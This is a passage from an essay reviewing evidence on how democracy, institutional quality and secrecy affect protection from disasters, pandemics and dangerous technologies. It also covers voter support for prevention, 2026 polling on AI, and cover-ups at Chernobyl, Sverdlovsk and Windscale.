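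With no other variables in the model, each extra point on the democracy scale is associated with about 36% fewer people affected by disasters. (The working paper's figure of 56.5% is the increase when democracy falls by a point.) When the model controls for income, population, population density, disaster frequency and institutional quality, the difference shrinks to about 13% and is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

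That model assumes that democracy has the same effect everywhere. To drop the assumption, Ahlbom and Povitkina added a term that multiplies the two scores:

log(people affected) = b0 + b1 × D + b2 × Q + b3 × D × Q + controls

If D rises by one point and Q stays the same, the left side changes by b1 + b3 × Q. The first number, b1, is the effect of democracy where institutional quality is zero, and b3 is the amount by which that effect changes with each point of quality. Their estimates are b1 = 0.471 and b3 = −0.106, so the effect of democracy is

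0.471 − 0.106 × Q

It changes sign at Q = −b1/b3, which is about 4.4. Because the outcome is a logarithm, raising e to the power of the effect gives the proportional change in people affected:

| Institutional quality (Q) | Effect of one more point of democracy on the logarithm | People affected per disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.259 | about 30% more |
| 4.4 | about 0 | no change |
| 6 | −0.165 | about 15% fewer |
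| 8 | −0.377 | about 31% fewer |

Among countries with a quality score below about 3, roughly the level of Bangladesh, the more democratic ones had more people affected by disasters, while among those above about 6, the level of Poland, the more democratic ones had fewer. These two ranges contain only 8% and 22% of the sample. For the other 70%, the model shows no clear effect of democracy.

In the same equation, the effect of better institutions on the number of people affected is 0.578 − 0.106 × D, where D is the democracy score. Better institutions therefore go with fewer people affected only when the score is above about 5.5. In the least democratic countries they went with more people affected, which Ahlbom and Povitkina call surprising. Their main sample leaves out Singapore, Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain for lack of data, and these are some of the autocracies most likely to contradict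 the result. Without them, the result is not strong evidence against the idea that a capable autocracy can protect people as well as a democracy can.

Ahlbom and Povitkina suggest that democracy might make disasters worse where institutions are weak because corrupt, short-sighted democratic governments bungle evacuations, while an autocrat may organise a strong emergency response to protect the regime's legitimacy. They contrast Haiti, which had almost no preparation for its 2010 earthquake, with China after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake. Thousands of children died there in badly built schools, but Chinese media concentrated on the heroism of the rescuers. The comparison shows how this could happen, but two cases are not enough to establish that it does. A simpler possibility is that more open governments count more of the people who need help.

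The pattern held when Ahlbom and Povitkina used a different democracy index and when they adjusted the number affected for population. But it appears only in comparisons between countries. When they followed the same countries over time, changes in democracy and institutional quality made no detectable difference. They point out that institutions change slowly and that shelters outlast the governments that built them. Still, the study does not show how many people a country would protect by becoming more democratic or by cleaning up its bureaucracy.

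### Wealth, peace and New Zealand

In Ahlbom and Povitkina's data, democracy has a correlation of 0.70 with national income and 0.68 with institutional quality, so there are few cases from which a regression can estimate their separate effects. Controlling for income helps, but it can also remove part of democracy's effect from the estimate. This happens, for example, if democracy makes a country richer over several decades and that wealth pays for sea walls.

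War complicates the comparison further. Vesco, von Uexkull and colleagues (2025), in *Political development predicts reduced human cost of flooding*, studied 2,225 floods from 2000 to 2018, counting a cross-border flood once for each country it hit. They used a flood database checked against satellite images. In principle it includes floods that killed nobody, so missing successes are less of a problem than in EM-DAT. They modelled reported deaths, allowing for the flood's severity and length, the number of people in its path, the terrain, national income and local development. They then added six political measures, two each for democracy, institutional quality and armed conflict.

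To estimate how much political conditions might affect flood deaths, Vesco and colleagues fitted a model to the floods of 2000–14 and used it to predict deaths in 311 floods from 2015 to 2018. The model predicted an average of about 93 deaths per flood using each country's actual political scores, and about 48 using New Zealand's 2018 scores for every country. Across the 311 floods, that is a difference of nearly 14,000 predicted deaths.

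The predicted reduction in deaths cannot all be attributed to democracy, because the exercise also assumes that every country is as peaceful as New Zealand. Armed conflict was consistently the best political predictor of flood deaths. When Vesco and colleagues changed one political measure at a time, the predicted reduction ranged from 4% to 48%. Accountable government and effective administration both improved the predictions, but the measures overlap so much that their ranking changed with the details of the model. Vesco and colleagues say that, apart from ending wars, they cannot tell which political improvements to prioritize. The calculation also assumes that the associations are causal, and no country could acquire New Zealand's institutions without changing in other ways.

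In one result more relevant to catastrophes, democracy and institutional quality made only a modest difference to deaths in a typical flood, but a larger one in the deadliest floods plausible under the model. If that is right, studies of average losses may understate the value of good government. However, severe floods are rare, and the data cover only 19 years.

Ahlbom and Povitkina found that democracy was associated with more disaster victims in countries whose institutional quality was below Bangladesh's. Yet Vesco and colleagues credit more democratic and capable governments in Bangladesh and India with large reductions in deaths from cyclones and the floods they bring, and *Peace and good institutions save lives from floods*, a summary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), also presents Bangladesh as a success. A national score for institutional quality can hide such successes,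 because a weak state may still be able to run one good warning service.

### COVID-19 and the problem of counting

COVID-19 reached nearly every country within months, which makes it a better test than disasters that strike in different places and years. Governments also had readiness scores from before the pandemic. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) used estimates of infections and deaths for 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They adjusted infection rates for factors including climate, altitude and income, and the share of infected people who died for factors including age, smoking and other diseases. They then tested whether the remaining differences between countries were associated with 12 preparedness indices, seven measures of health-care capacity and ten social and political conditions.

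The preparedness indices had no meaningful association with either outcome. A checklist of plans and laboratories may therefore be a poor guide to readiness for a catastrophe, although the indices may still have measured things that would matter in another outbreak. Lower corruption and higher trust, both in government and in other people, were associated with fewer infections. Bollyky and colleagues estimate that the world would have had about 13% fewer infections if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, and 40% fewer if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in other people. Both estimates assume that trust caused the difference, and people living under a dictatorship may not tell pollsters that they distrust the government. Bollyky and colleagues also tested electoral democracy and government effectiveness, but neither is among the main associations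 they report. Most of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained.

Autocracies seemed to do better than democracies in official COVID-19 death figures. People who believed autocracies had an advantage pointed to their power to impose lockdowns quickly, without debate or opposition. *Political regime, data transparency, and COVID-19 death cases* (Annaka, 2021) found no clear autocratic advantage across about 108 countries after accounting for how openly governments publish data. *Blessing or Curse of Democracy?* (Badman, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared official deaths with excess deaths, the number above what would be expected from earlier years, and found signs of substantial under-reporting by authoritarian governments and fragile states.

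Suppose an autocracy has 300 excess deaths per 100,000 people and reports 100 of them as COVID-19 deaths, while a democracy has 200 and reports 180. The autocracy's official death rate would be just over half the democracy's, although its excess death rate would be one and a half times as high.

Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?*, found that autocracies' advantage in Covid-19 deaths probably existed only in official figures, and that autocracies had a larger gap between official and excess deaths. They argue that every government would like to look successful, but democracies usually have health agencies that report independently and journalists who notice when the numbers look wrong. A government can understate deaths without inventing figures by counting only people who died in hospital, or only those who had tested positive.

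Excess deaths are also an imperfect measure. They include people who stayed away from hospital and died of something else, while lockdowns lowered the count by preventing other deaths, such as those from influenza, which almost disappeared. Neumayer and Plümper tried to allow for such differences, but one of their controls was the infection rate, which governments can also under-report. Turkey stopped publishing total deaths, so the relatively low Turkish death rate that Bollyky and colleagues contrast with neighbouring Bulgaria's must rely heavily on statistical modelling.

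A poor country without a working death register will under-count deaths even if its ministers are honest. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* links more effective government to more complete COVID-19 data. Excess deaths are also hardest to calculate in poor countries without working registers, so many of these countries drop out of the comparison.

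Evidence against an autocratic advantage does not show that democracies do better. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* goes further than Annaka or Neumayer and Plümper, and reports fewer excess deaths in countries with better democracies. But it also cites a study of 42 countries in which excess mortality was 8 percentage points higher under populist governments, many of which had won elections. The decisions of individual governments, which official inquiries have since examined, can matter more than regime type.

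### Hazards that a state creates

Unlike floods, technological risks often come from projects that governments want, such as nuclear weapons, reactors or a leading AI industry, and a minister who has promoted a dangerous project has reasons to play down its risks. The Great Leap Forward is the closest parallel in this evidence, because the Chinese government's own policies did much to cause the famine. It supports Sen's view that a government needs critics who can tell it to stop. But critics need evidence. Any reporter who can reach hungry people can see them, whereas only a few engineers may know about a flaw in a secret weapons programme. Soviet officials, for example, concealed nuclear accidents.

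Quiroz Flores and Smith found that democratic leaders lose office when many people die in a disaster, but this incentive to protect people is also weaker for a danger that has not yet killed anyone. A president who accepts a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe will probably leave office before one happens, so voters will have no deaths to punish the president for. Protection from such dangers therefore depends at least as much on voters rewarding prevention before a disaster as on their punishing failure afterwards.

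These studies also measure how well governments protect their own people, not how much danger they create for others. A rich democracy could have excellent hospitals and flood defences and still build a weapon that threatens the rest of the world.

The evidence on corruption and weak administration is easier to apply to technology. A bribed or incompetent inspector can overlook a fault in a reactor as easily as in a school, and an election won't lead to repairs unless someone finds the fault and has the authority to order them.

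## Will voters and politicians pay for prevention?

Suppose a city has a 2% chance of a severe flood each year. The chance of at least one flood in a four-year term is about 8% (1 − 0.98^4), so a mayor who builds a $1 billion flood wall will probably face the next election before it has prevented any damage. If the wall would prevent $5 billion of damage in each flood, it would save an average of $100 million a year. Ignoring interest, that adds up to $5 billion over 50 years, five times the wall's cost, but only $400 million over the mayor's term.

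Even if a flood comes, voters see dry streets and have to imagine the damage that the flood wall prevented. If the mayor had skipped the wall and paid compensation afterwards, voters would have noticed the payments more easily. Politicians have even less incentive to prevent rarer dangers.

All this assumes that voters reward only what they can see. Political scientists have tested the assumption on American floods, storms and fires.

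### Votes for relief but not for preparedness

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combined election returns, federal spending records and estimates of disaster damage for US counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief meant money spent after a disaster, much of it paid directly to people such as farmers who had lost crops. Preparedness meant money spent beforehand, for example on flood control, firefighter training and hurricane planning. The federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

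They then estimated whether the president's party did better in a county when the government had spent more there in the three years before an election. Comparing each county with itself over time removes the effect of lasting differences between places such as rural Kansas and Miami. They also adjusted for national swings, disaster damage and the party's previous vote in the county.

Relief spending won votes for the president's party, while preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the party. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a 1% rise in relief costs about $122 million over four years and gains about 4,500 votes out of 100 million, or about $27,000 per extra vote.

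Yet preparedness seems to have been worth far more than it cost. They reached their estimate in five steps:

1. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles went with 0.105% less disaster damage in the next cycle.
2. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so the saving is about $49.4 million.
3. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so the extra 1% costs $6.7 million.
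4. Dividing the saving by the cost gives about $7.37 of avoided damage per dollar in a single cycle.
5. Flood defences outlast one cycle but wear out. With 4% interest and 6% depreciation a year, the savings over all future cycles are worth about $15 today.

The $15 is a rough figure. Using the ends of the 95% confidence interval in the first step gives a range of about $3 to $27. The $15 is also an average over projects that officials chose to fund, and Healy and Malhotra expect the best unfunded project to save somewhat less. Even at $3, though, preparedness would save more than it costs.

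Healy and Malhotra called voters myopic, but they did not mean that voters remember only the last few months, since spending in the year before an election had much the same effect as spending over three years. Voters did not reward preparedness projects that began and finished within one presidential term, or unusually large ones. They rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, but not relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending is also for shared needs, with only 0.4% going to individuals, so the data cannot show whether voters would reward preparedness money paid directly to them.

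A very large disaster can change this for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, Californians approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. The measure passed easily even in Los Angeles, which most of the money would not protect. In New Orleans, 30% of residents in late 2006 named levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed, which explains some of the fall but probably not all.

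### What voters say when someone asks them

Voters may want something different from what they reward in elections. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 more in 2023, using quotas and weights instead of random samples. In the first survey, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would do the opposite. More people favored prevention than relief even among Trump voters, people with little trust in government and people who saw no need to rely on experts. After a warning that taxes might rise, these groups were less likely than other respondents to support spending more on prevention, with around half in favor.

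People often agree with whatever a survey puts in front of them, so Gilens and colleagues tested whether respondents' answers would change when they read opposing arguments. They gave respondents nine reasons to favour prevention and ten to favour relief, in random order. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for prioritising prevention was 0.80 among people who had read only the case for it and 0.72 among those who had read both cases. The corresponding scores for relief were 0.61 and 0.55. Before mentioning prevention, they had also asked an open question about disaster spending, and 30% of respondents raised prevention while 33% raised relief.

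Respondents then judged an imaginary governor seeking re-election. In some versions the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, and in others the governor had refused to do so. Spending on prevention raised support for the governor 3.3 times as much as spending on relief did. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

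People don't have to pay a hypothetical tax rise they support, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 12 state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Eleven were general-election referendums proposed by legislatures. Voters approved nine of these (82%), compared with 75% of all such referendums over a similar period, but one more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73%. Politicians may also wait for a disaster before holding the vote. Healy and Malhotra attribute the success of one of the 12, California's 2006 flood measure, partly to Hurricane Katrina. The ballot results show that prevention is about as popular as other measures that legislators put to a referendum.

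In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino stress that this is significantly below half, whereas Gilens and colleagues count it as strong support. Strong support is the better reading when the 48% is compared with actual budgets. Bechtel and Mannino report that federal authorities spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, so preparedness received roughly 3% of the total.

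Other answers in the same survey are less encouraging. Bechtel and Mannino described a dam on a river that floods once every ten years. The dam would cut the damage from a flood by $20 million, but even at a price of $2 million, more than 30% of respondents opposed it or were indifferent.

Bechtel and Mannino found that living through a disaster had no consistent effect on people's preferences, whether they measured exposure by respondents' own accounts or by records of damage in their counties. But people who read that better preparation could have reduced the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave about $5 million more to preparedness than people who had not. This is mildly encouraging for dangers that nobody has lived through, since public support may depend more on a convincing case that prevention works than on experience of a disaster. But the effect was small, and the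 experiment measured it only minutes after people had read the figures.

Legislators may underestimate how much voters care about disaster preparedness. In *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed the public and state legislators. They found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators tended to believe that voters cared more about relief. After learning what their state spent and what past disasters had cost it, members of the public on average wanted about six times the current spending on both, as Gilens and colleagues report. Legislators also said that they would respond less to attentive voters' wishes on preparedness, so correcting their belief about voters might not be enough to change their behaviour.

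Short, one of the three researchers behind the 2021 and 2023 surveys, says in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that officials are wrong to expect no reward, or even punishment, for spending on prevention. Healy and Malhotra found that preparedness spending did not measurably lose presidents votes, which supports Short's claim about punishment, though few voters would have noticed an expense of around a dollar per person. But they also found that voters did not reward the spending, which contradicts his claim about rewards.

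### Why popular prevention wins few votes

Both sets of findings can be true if voters like prevention but rarely learn that a government has paid for it. Every survey respondent read about the governor's spending immediately before judging it. Outside the survey, voters are less likely to hear about a drainage scheme, which might get a paragraph in the local paper, than about a relief effort that leads the television news.

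A politician's reward for spending is roughly the share of voters who notice it multiplied by its effect on their votes. If the survey's ratio of 3.3 is correct and 60% of voters hear about relief, prevention earns as many votes as relief when about 18% hear about it (60% ÷ 3.3). If only 5% hear about it, prevention earns a little over a quarter as many. In that hypothetical case, a politician who wants votes will choose relief, even though voters would reward prevention more if they heard about it.

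In this case, voters have sensible preferences about prevention and lack only information about what their government did. This problem differs from the voter ignorance that Porter and Gibbons cite against democracy, and it is easier to fix, through publicity or an independent audit of the country's preparedness.

The evidence for this explanation is limited. Healy and Malhotra had no data on media coverage, and if visibility were the whole problem, the largest projects should have won at least a few votes. The most suggestive case is Project Impact, a late-1990s programme in which the Federal Emergency Management Agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and worked openly with local businesses and leaders. The Democrats, who then held the presidency, did 1.9% better in those counties between 1996 and 2000, relative to the rest of the country. But the agency did not choose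 the communities at random, so something else about them may explain the difference.

Voters may also know about prevention and approve of it but vote on other issues, and more publicity would do little to change that. Respondents learned almost nothing about the imaginary governor except a decision on disaster spending. In a real election, voters also weigh prices, crime and party loyalty, and a policy with 69% support can lose to one that a tenth of voters care about intensely.

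### Institutions for future generations

Several countries have instead given somebody in government the job of looking ahead, whatever voters happen to notice.

Finland's parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. It consists of 17 members of parliament. The government presents a report on long-term questions once in each parliamentary term, and the committee replies. The committee also studies new technologies and advises other committees, but it does little work on bills and cannot block them. Any influence it has comes from changing what politicians know and talk about, which is hard to measure. The state stockpiles of medical supplies that Finland had when the COVID-19 pandemic began grew out of Cold War planning, so they are not evidence of the committee's influence.

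Wales went further in 2015 with a law that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The law also created a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review public bodies and recommend changes. A body has to publish a response and follow the recommendation unless it has a good reason not to, but the commissioner cannot fine or overrule it. Supporters often cite a planned motorway near Newport, which the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed and the Welsh government cancelled in 2019. The first minister, Mark Drakeford, gave cost and environmental harm as reasons, and he might have reached the same decision without her.

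Israel's Commission for Future Generations, which began work in 2001 under a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, had more leverage. It could demand information from ministries and ask for time to prepare an opinion on a bill, which in practice could delay the legislation. Members of parliament came to resent the interference and the expense. They did not replace Shoham when his term ended in 2006, and later abolished the post. Hungary had a separate parliamentary commissioner for future generations from 2008, with powers to investigate environmental complaints, obtain documents and comment on bills. In 2012 a reorganisation moved the job into the general ombudsman's office, under a deputy with less independence.

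The two offices best able to obstruct a government lost their independence within about five years, while the two with weaker powers have survived. Four cases are too few to establish a rule. An office that can stop a popular project needs voters or parties willing to defend it, and voters who don't value prevention enough to base their votes on it may not defend the office either.

The philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill proposed a more ambitious set of reforms in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021). Government research institutes would study the long-term effects of policy, and posterity impact assessments would describe a proposed law's likely effects on later generations. Citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot from the public, would have a mandate to speak for future people, and a chamber of the legislature would represent them. The first two reforms provide information,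 which a legislature can ignore. No country has given a chamber for future generations real legislative power, so there is no track record for judging the last proposal.

The existing offices provide little evidence about catastrophic technology. Their best-known disputes concern roads, pollution and planning, where the harm is gradual and opponents of a project can identify the places it would affect.

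### AI as a live test

Americans already worry about an AI catastrophe, although none has happened. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September survey by Quinnipiac University Poll, found that 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. An October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

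About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI development was too fast. Few people thought either party would handle AI better than the other, so neither had much of an advantage to exploit.

These figures are little help in judging what people would give up for safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 adults, comes closer to measuring this. Most respondents wanted AI development to slow down, but very few wanted it to stop. Most also thought that the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and they hoped for medical and scientific discoveries. If the government slowed American companies without an agreement with China, it would risk letting China develop AI faster.

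In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from a think tank that favours light regulation, collects polling on whether AI influenced votes. Less than 1% of the electorate named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress, and in a Gallup poll the subject ranked 10th out of 11. Yet 55% of voters in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi called it a crucial or major factor. Both results can be true because a voter can name only one top issue but can call many issues major factors. Voters who gave AI that weight leaned Democratic, though many may have been Democrats anyway.

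Hashim (2026) concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) add in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that AI was probably connected to issues that did, such as the economy, corruption and a feeling that government serves the wealthy. If so, some of the pressure on politicians to restrain AI companies has little to do with human survival, and a law on jobs or electricity bills might relieve it.

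Politicians may act anyway. Hashim expects Congress to pass strong AI legislation in 2027, partly because campaign groups that favour AI safety did well and the industry's main group lost the only competitive race it entered. Members of Congress would then have less reason to fear the industry's money. This is a forecast, and a president who has opposed slowing AI down would still have to sign the bill. But it shows how prevention could become law without being the issue that decides an election. Legislators act on what they believe about voters and donors, and Anderson and colleagues' survey suggests that those beliefs can be far from what voters want.

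The ballot measures that came closest to a decision about AI were on data centres. More than 30 measures to restrict them passed, 21 of them in Ohio. Some banned or suspended construction, while others only required approval or changed zoning rules. A dangerous capability inside an AI model is much harder for voters to see than a data centre, which is a large building with a known address that they can vote against before anyone builds it.

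## What happens when dangerous technology is run in secret?

Governments have often hidden the failures of dangerous technologies from the public, and sometimes from the engineers running the equipment. This secrecy protects the people responsible and prevents voters from judging the danger. When engineers are not told about a failure, their ignorance can also help cause the next accident.

### The flaw at Chernobyl

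On 26 April 1986, a test at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine destroyed its fourth reactor. The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which the chain reaction could speed up when cooling water turned to steam. Its control rods slowed the reaction by absorbing neutrons, but most had a length of graphite attached below. When a fully withdrawn rod dropped into the core in an emergency, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so an emergency shutdown could briefly speed up the reaction.

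Soviet engineers had several warnings. An accident damaged an RBMK at the Leningrad plant in 1975, and fuel failed in another at Chernobyl in 1982. In 1983, engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered the fault in the control rods. The chief designer's organisation told the other plants that it would limit how many rods operators could pull out completely. It never did, and the matter was apparently forgotten, according to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by experts who advise the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

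The Leningrad accident did lead to a new rule. Operators needed the chief engineer's permission to run the reactor with the equivalent of fewer than 26 rods in the core, and below 15 they had to shut it down. Nuclear Engineering International explains that the staff at Chernobyl thought the rule was for spreading power evenly through the core. No manual mentioned that with too few rods inserted, the emergency shutdown could raise the reactor's power instead of cutting it. The computer that calculated the equivalent number of rods was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to give a result. The staff broke the rule during the test, but nobody had told them how important it was. They also did not know what had gone wrong at Leningrad, because the organisations running the plants shared little information.

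Secrecy was not the only cause. The plants did receive a notice about the rods, but many people in the industry thought the dangerous conditions would never occur. The IAEA's advisers believed an independent safety review would surely have found the design flaws. The Soviet regulator was too weak to insist on such a review or to resist pressure to keep producing electricity.

In August 1986, Soviet scientists presented their explanation of the Chernobyl accident to foreign experts in Vienna. They conceded some weaknesses in the design (Los Angeles Times, *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*) but mostly blamed the operators for breaking rules. They did not mention the fault in the control rods. The IAEA's advisers found the account plausible and repeated much of it in a report that September.

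Foreign analysts then had trouble reproducing the power surge from the Soviet figures, so they looked for an additional cause and found that the rods could have been one. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect at a conference in 1987. That year, a Soviet court sentenced Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer who had supervised the test, to ten years in prison.

After a Soviet commission re-examined the accident, the IAEA's advisers revised their report in 1992. Some of the actions first reported as violations had broken no rule. For example, Soviet experts had said in 1986 that the rules forbade running the reactor for long below 700 megawatts, but no such rule had existed. The advisers now put more emphasis on the reactor's design and on weak regulation. They still criticised the operators for changing the test on the spot, instead of stopping, when they failed to reach the planned power.

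Soviet engineers began planning changes to the other RBMK reactors soon after the accident, so the misleading explanation did not prevent repairs. The earlier silence did more harm because it left the operators unaware that their emergency shutdown might fail.

### Tainted meat in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. US agencies suspected an accidental release from a military laboratory in the city, which would have been evidence that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention's ban on such weapons. The treaty had no routine inspections, and the two governments argued for years without settling the question. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had studied the dispute, found the Soviet explanation plausible in the 1980s.

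After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson could investigate in person. In 1992 his team interviewed local doctors and visited cemeteries, as Medical Xpress (2016) describes. They also visited the victims' families, according to The Scientist's *Matthew Meselson*. The team wanted to know where each victim had lived and worked.

Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther south along the same line, which ran parallel to the wind shortly before the outbreak, a pattern that tainted meat would not explain. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) concluded that the laboratory had accidentally released anthrax into the air. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) summarised a separate study of the people who died, which also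 found that they had inhaled the spores.

The official story protected a weapons programme that the Soviet Union went on expanding in secret. It also kept people living downwind from demanding that the government move or close the laboratory. Meselson's change of mind shows how little even a well-qualified outsider can do without access. Once he had access, his team identified the source using interviews, a map and weather records.

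### The Windscale report

Democratic governments hide accidents too. On 10 October 1957, a fire broke out at Windscale, in north-west England, in a reactor that made plutonium for British nuclear weapons. The government could not hide the fire itself, because officials had to confiscate milk from 200 square miles of countryside (EBSCO, *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation*).

A committee under the physicist William Penney interviewed 37 people, examined 73 exhibits and reported 16 days after the fire. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told his cabinet that publishing the report would not be in the public interest. His government published a white paper in November based on the inquiry, but tried to recover every copy of the full report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy*. The public first saw the report in January 1988, under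 the rule that opened most British government papers after 30 years.

Macmillan was trying to persuade the United States to resume nuclear co-operation. IOP Publishing's *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents* quotes the journal's editor, Richard Wakeford, as saying that Macmillan feared the failings described in the report would put the negotiations at risk. Yet the government gave information from the inquiry to an American atomic energy team, so it may have worried more about public criticism in the two countries than about what American experts would think.

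Hansard's *HC Deb 22 January 1988 vol 125 c887W* (1988) records that when the papers came out, a British energy minister told Parliament they contained nothing new about the causes or effects of the fire. Even if he was right, the public had waited 30 years to read what the investigators had concluded about the people and organisations in charge. Macmillan had died just over a year before the papers' release. But Britain never restarted either of the two Windscale reactors, so the concealment did not leave operators running a reactor whose dangers they did not understand.

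Less than two weeks before the Windscale fire, a tank of nuclear waste exploded near Kyshtym in the Soviet Urals. Soviet officials did not acknowledge the accident until 1989.

### Reassurances about fallout

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) developed nuclear weapons and was also responsible for protecting people from the tests. Congress later tried to remove this conflict by splitting the agency. From 1953 to 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the AEC denied the tests harmed anyone's health and attacked its critics, although its own studies raised doubts about radioactive strontium in food. It also cites a 2001 government study that tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United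 States.

Ranchers downwind of the Nevada test site had an early warning in the spring and summer of 1953, when about 1,420 pregnant ewes and 2,970 newborn lambs died there, according to testimony reported in the Cibola Citizen's *Requiem for RECA*. The ranchers sued and lost. In 1980 a House subcommittee concluded that fallout had probably killed the sheep and that the Atomic Energy Commission had disregarded and suppressed the evidence, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bomb tests*. The subcommittee also found that the government had failed to protect local people. According to Good's *Damned Stupid Old Guinea Pigs*, they had deserved at least to know when each test would take place and how to protect themselves.

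Residents also went to court. The journalist Susan Stranaham describes how a federal task force unanimously concluded that fallout had in all probability caused a small number of illnesses or deaths, but the White House disbanded it. In 1984, after a long trial, a federal judge upheld 10 of 24 claims, ruling that the government had negligently failed to follow its own safety guidelines. According to the Los Angeles Times (1988), an appeals court reversed the decision in 1987 because American law protects the government from lawsuits over many of its policy choices. The trial brought out much evidence about what officials had known, but the plaintiffs received no damages. Congress created a compensation scheme in 1990.

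### Baby teeth and the test ban

Fallout was hard to keep secret because scientists outside government could measure it. Strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, behaves like calcium in the body. It passes from grass to cows' milk and then into children's bones and teeth. In 1958 a group of scientists and residents in St Louis, Missouri, began asking parents for their children's baby teeth, and a local dental school tested them.

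According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*, the results suggested that the average St Louis child born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as one born in 1950. That finding came too late to influence the test ban treaty, because children born in 1963 did not start losing teeth until about 1969. However, the organisers had sent some earlier results to President Kennedy's science adviser, and one of the researchers, Eric Reiss, had presented earlier results to the Senate in support of the treaty.

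In August 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In a speech that July, Kennedy had spoken of children "with cancer in their bones". PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage*, an article sympathetic to the campaign, acknowledges that he was already seeking a treaty.

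Historians disagree about how much public protest mattered. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, considers public opinion the critical factor in both the pause in testing that began in 1958 and Kennedy's treaty. In *Looking Back*, he also gives a critical role to Norman Cousins, a private citizen. At an event described in the Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb*, the historian David Patterson called the movement only one of several important influences. Stan Riveles, a retired arms control negotiator, added that officials were both responding to public opinion and trying to shape it.

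The documents that Burr and Montford collected support Patterson's view. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he wanted to isolate China, which was close to building a bomb. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had also made both superpowers more eager for an agreement. But the treaty ended the tests that spread the most fallout and let weapons development continue underground, which is roughly what one would expect if governments were responding to public fear of contamination. Higuchi argues in *Political Fallout* that a worldwide struggle over the science and acceptability of the risk turned fallout into an unacceptable hazard.

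But the negotiators also had a technical reason to leave out underground tests, which were hard to distinguish from earthquakes. American officials originally wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. They later decided that 8 to 10 would be enough, and Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered only 2 or 3. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. Soviet secrecy therefore helped prevent a complete ban.

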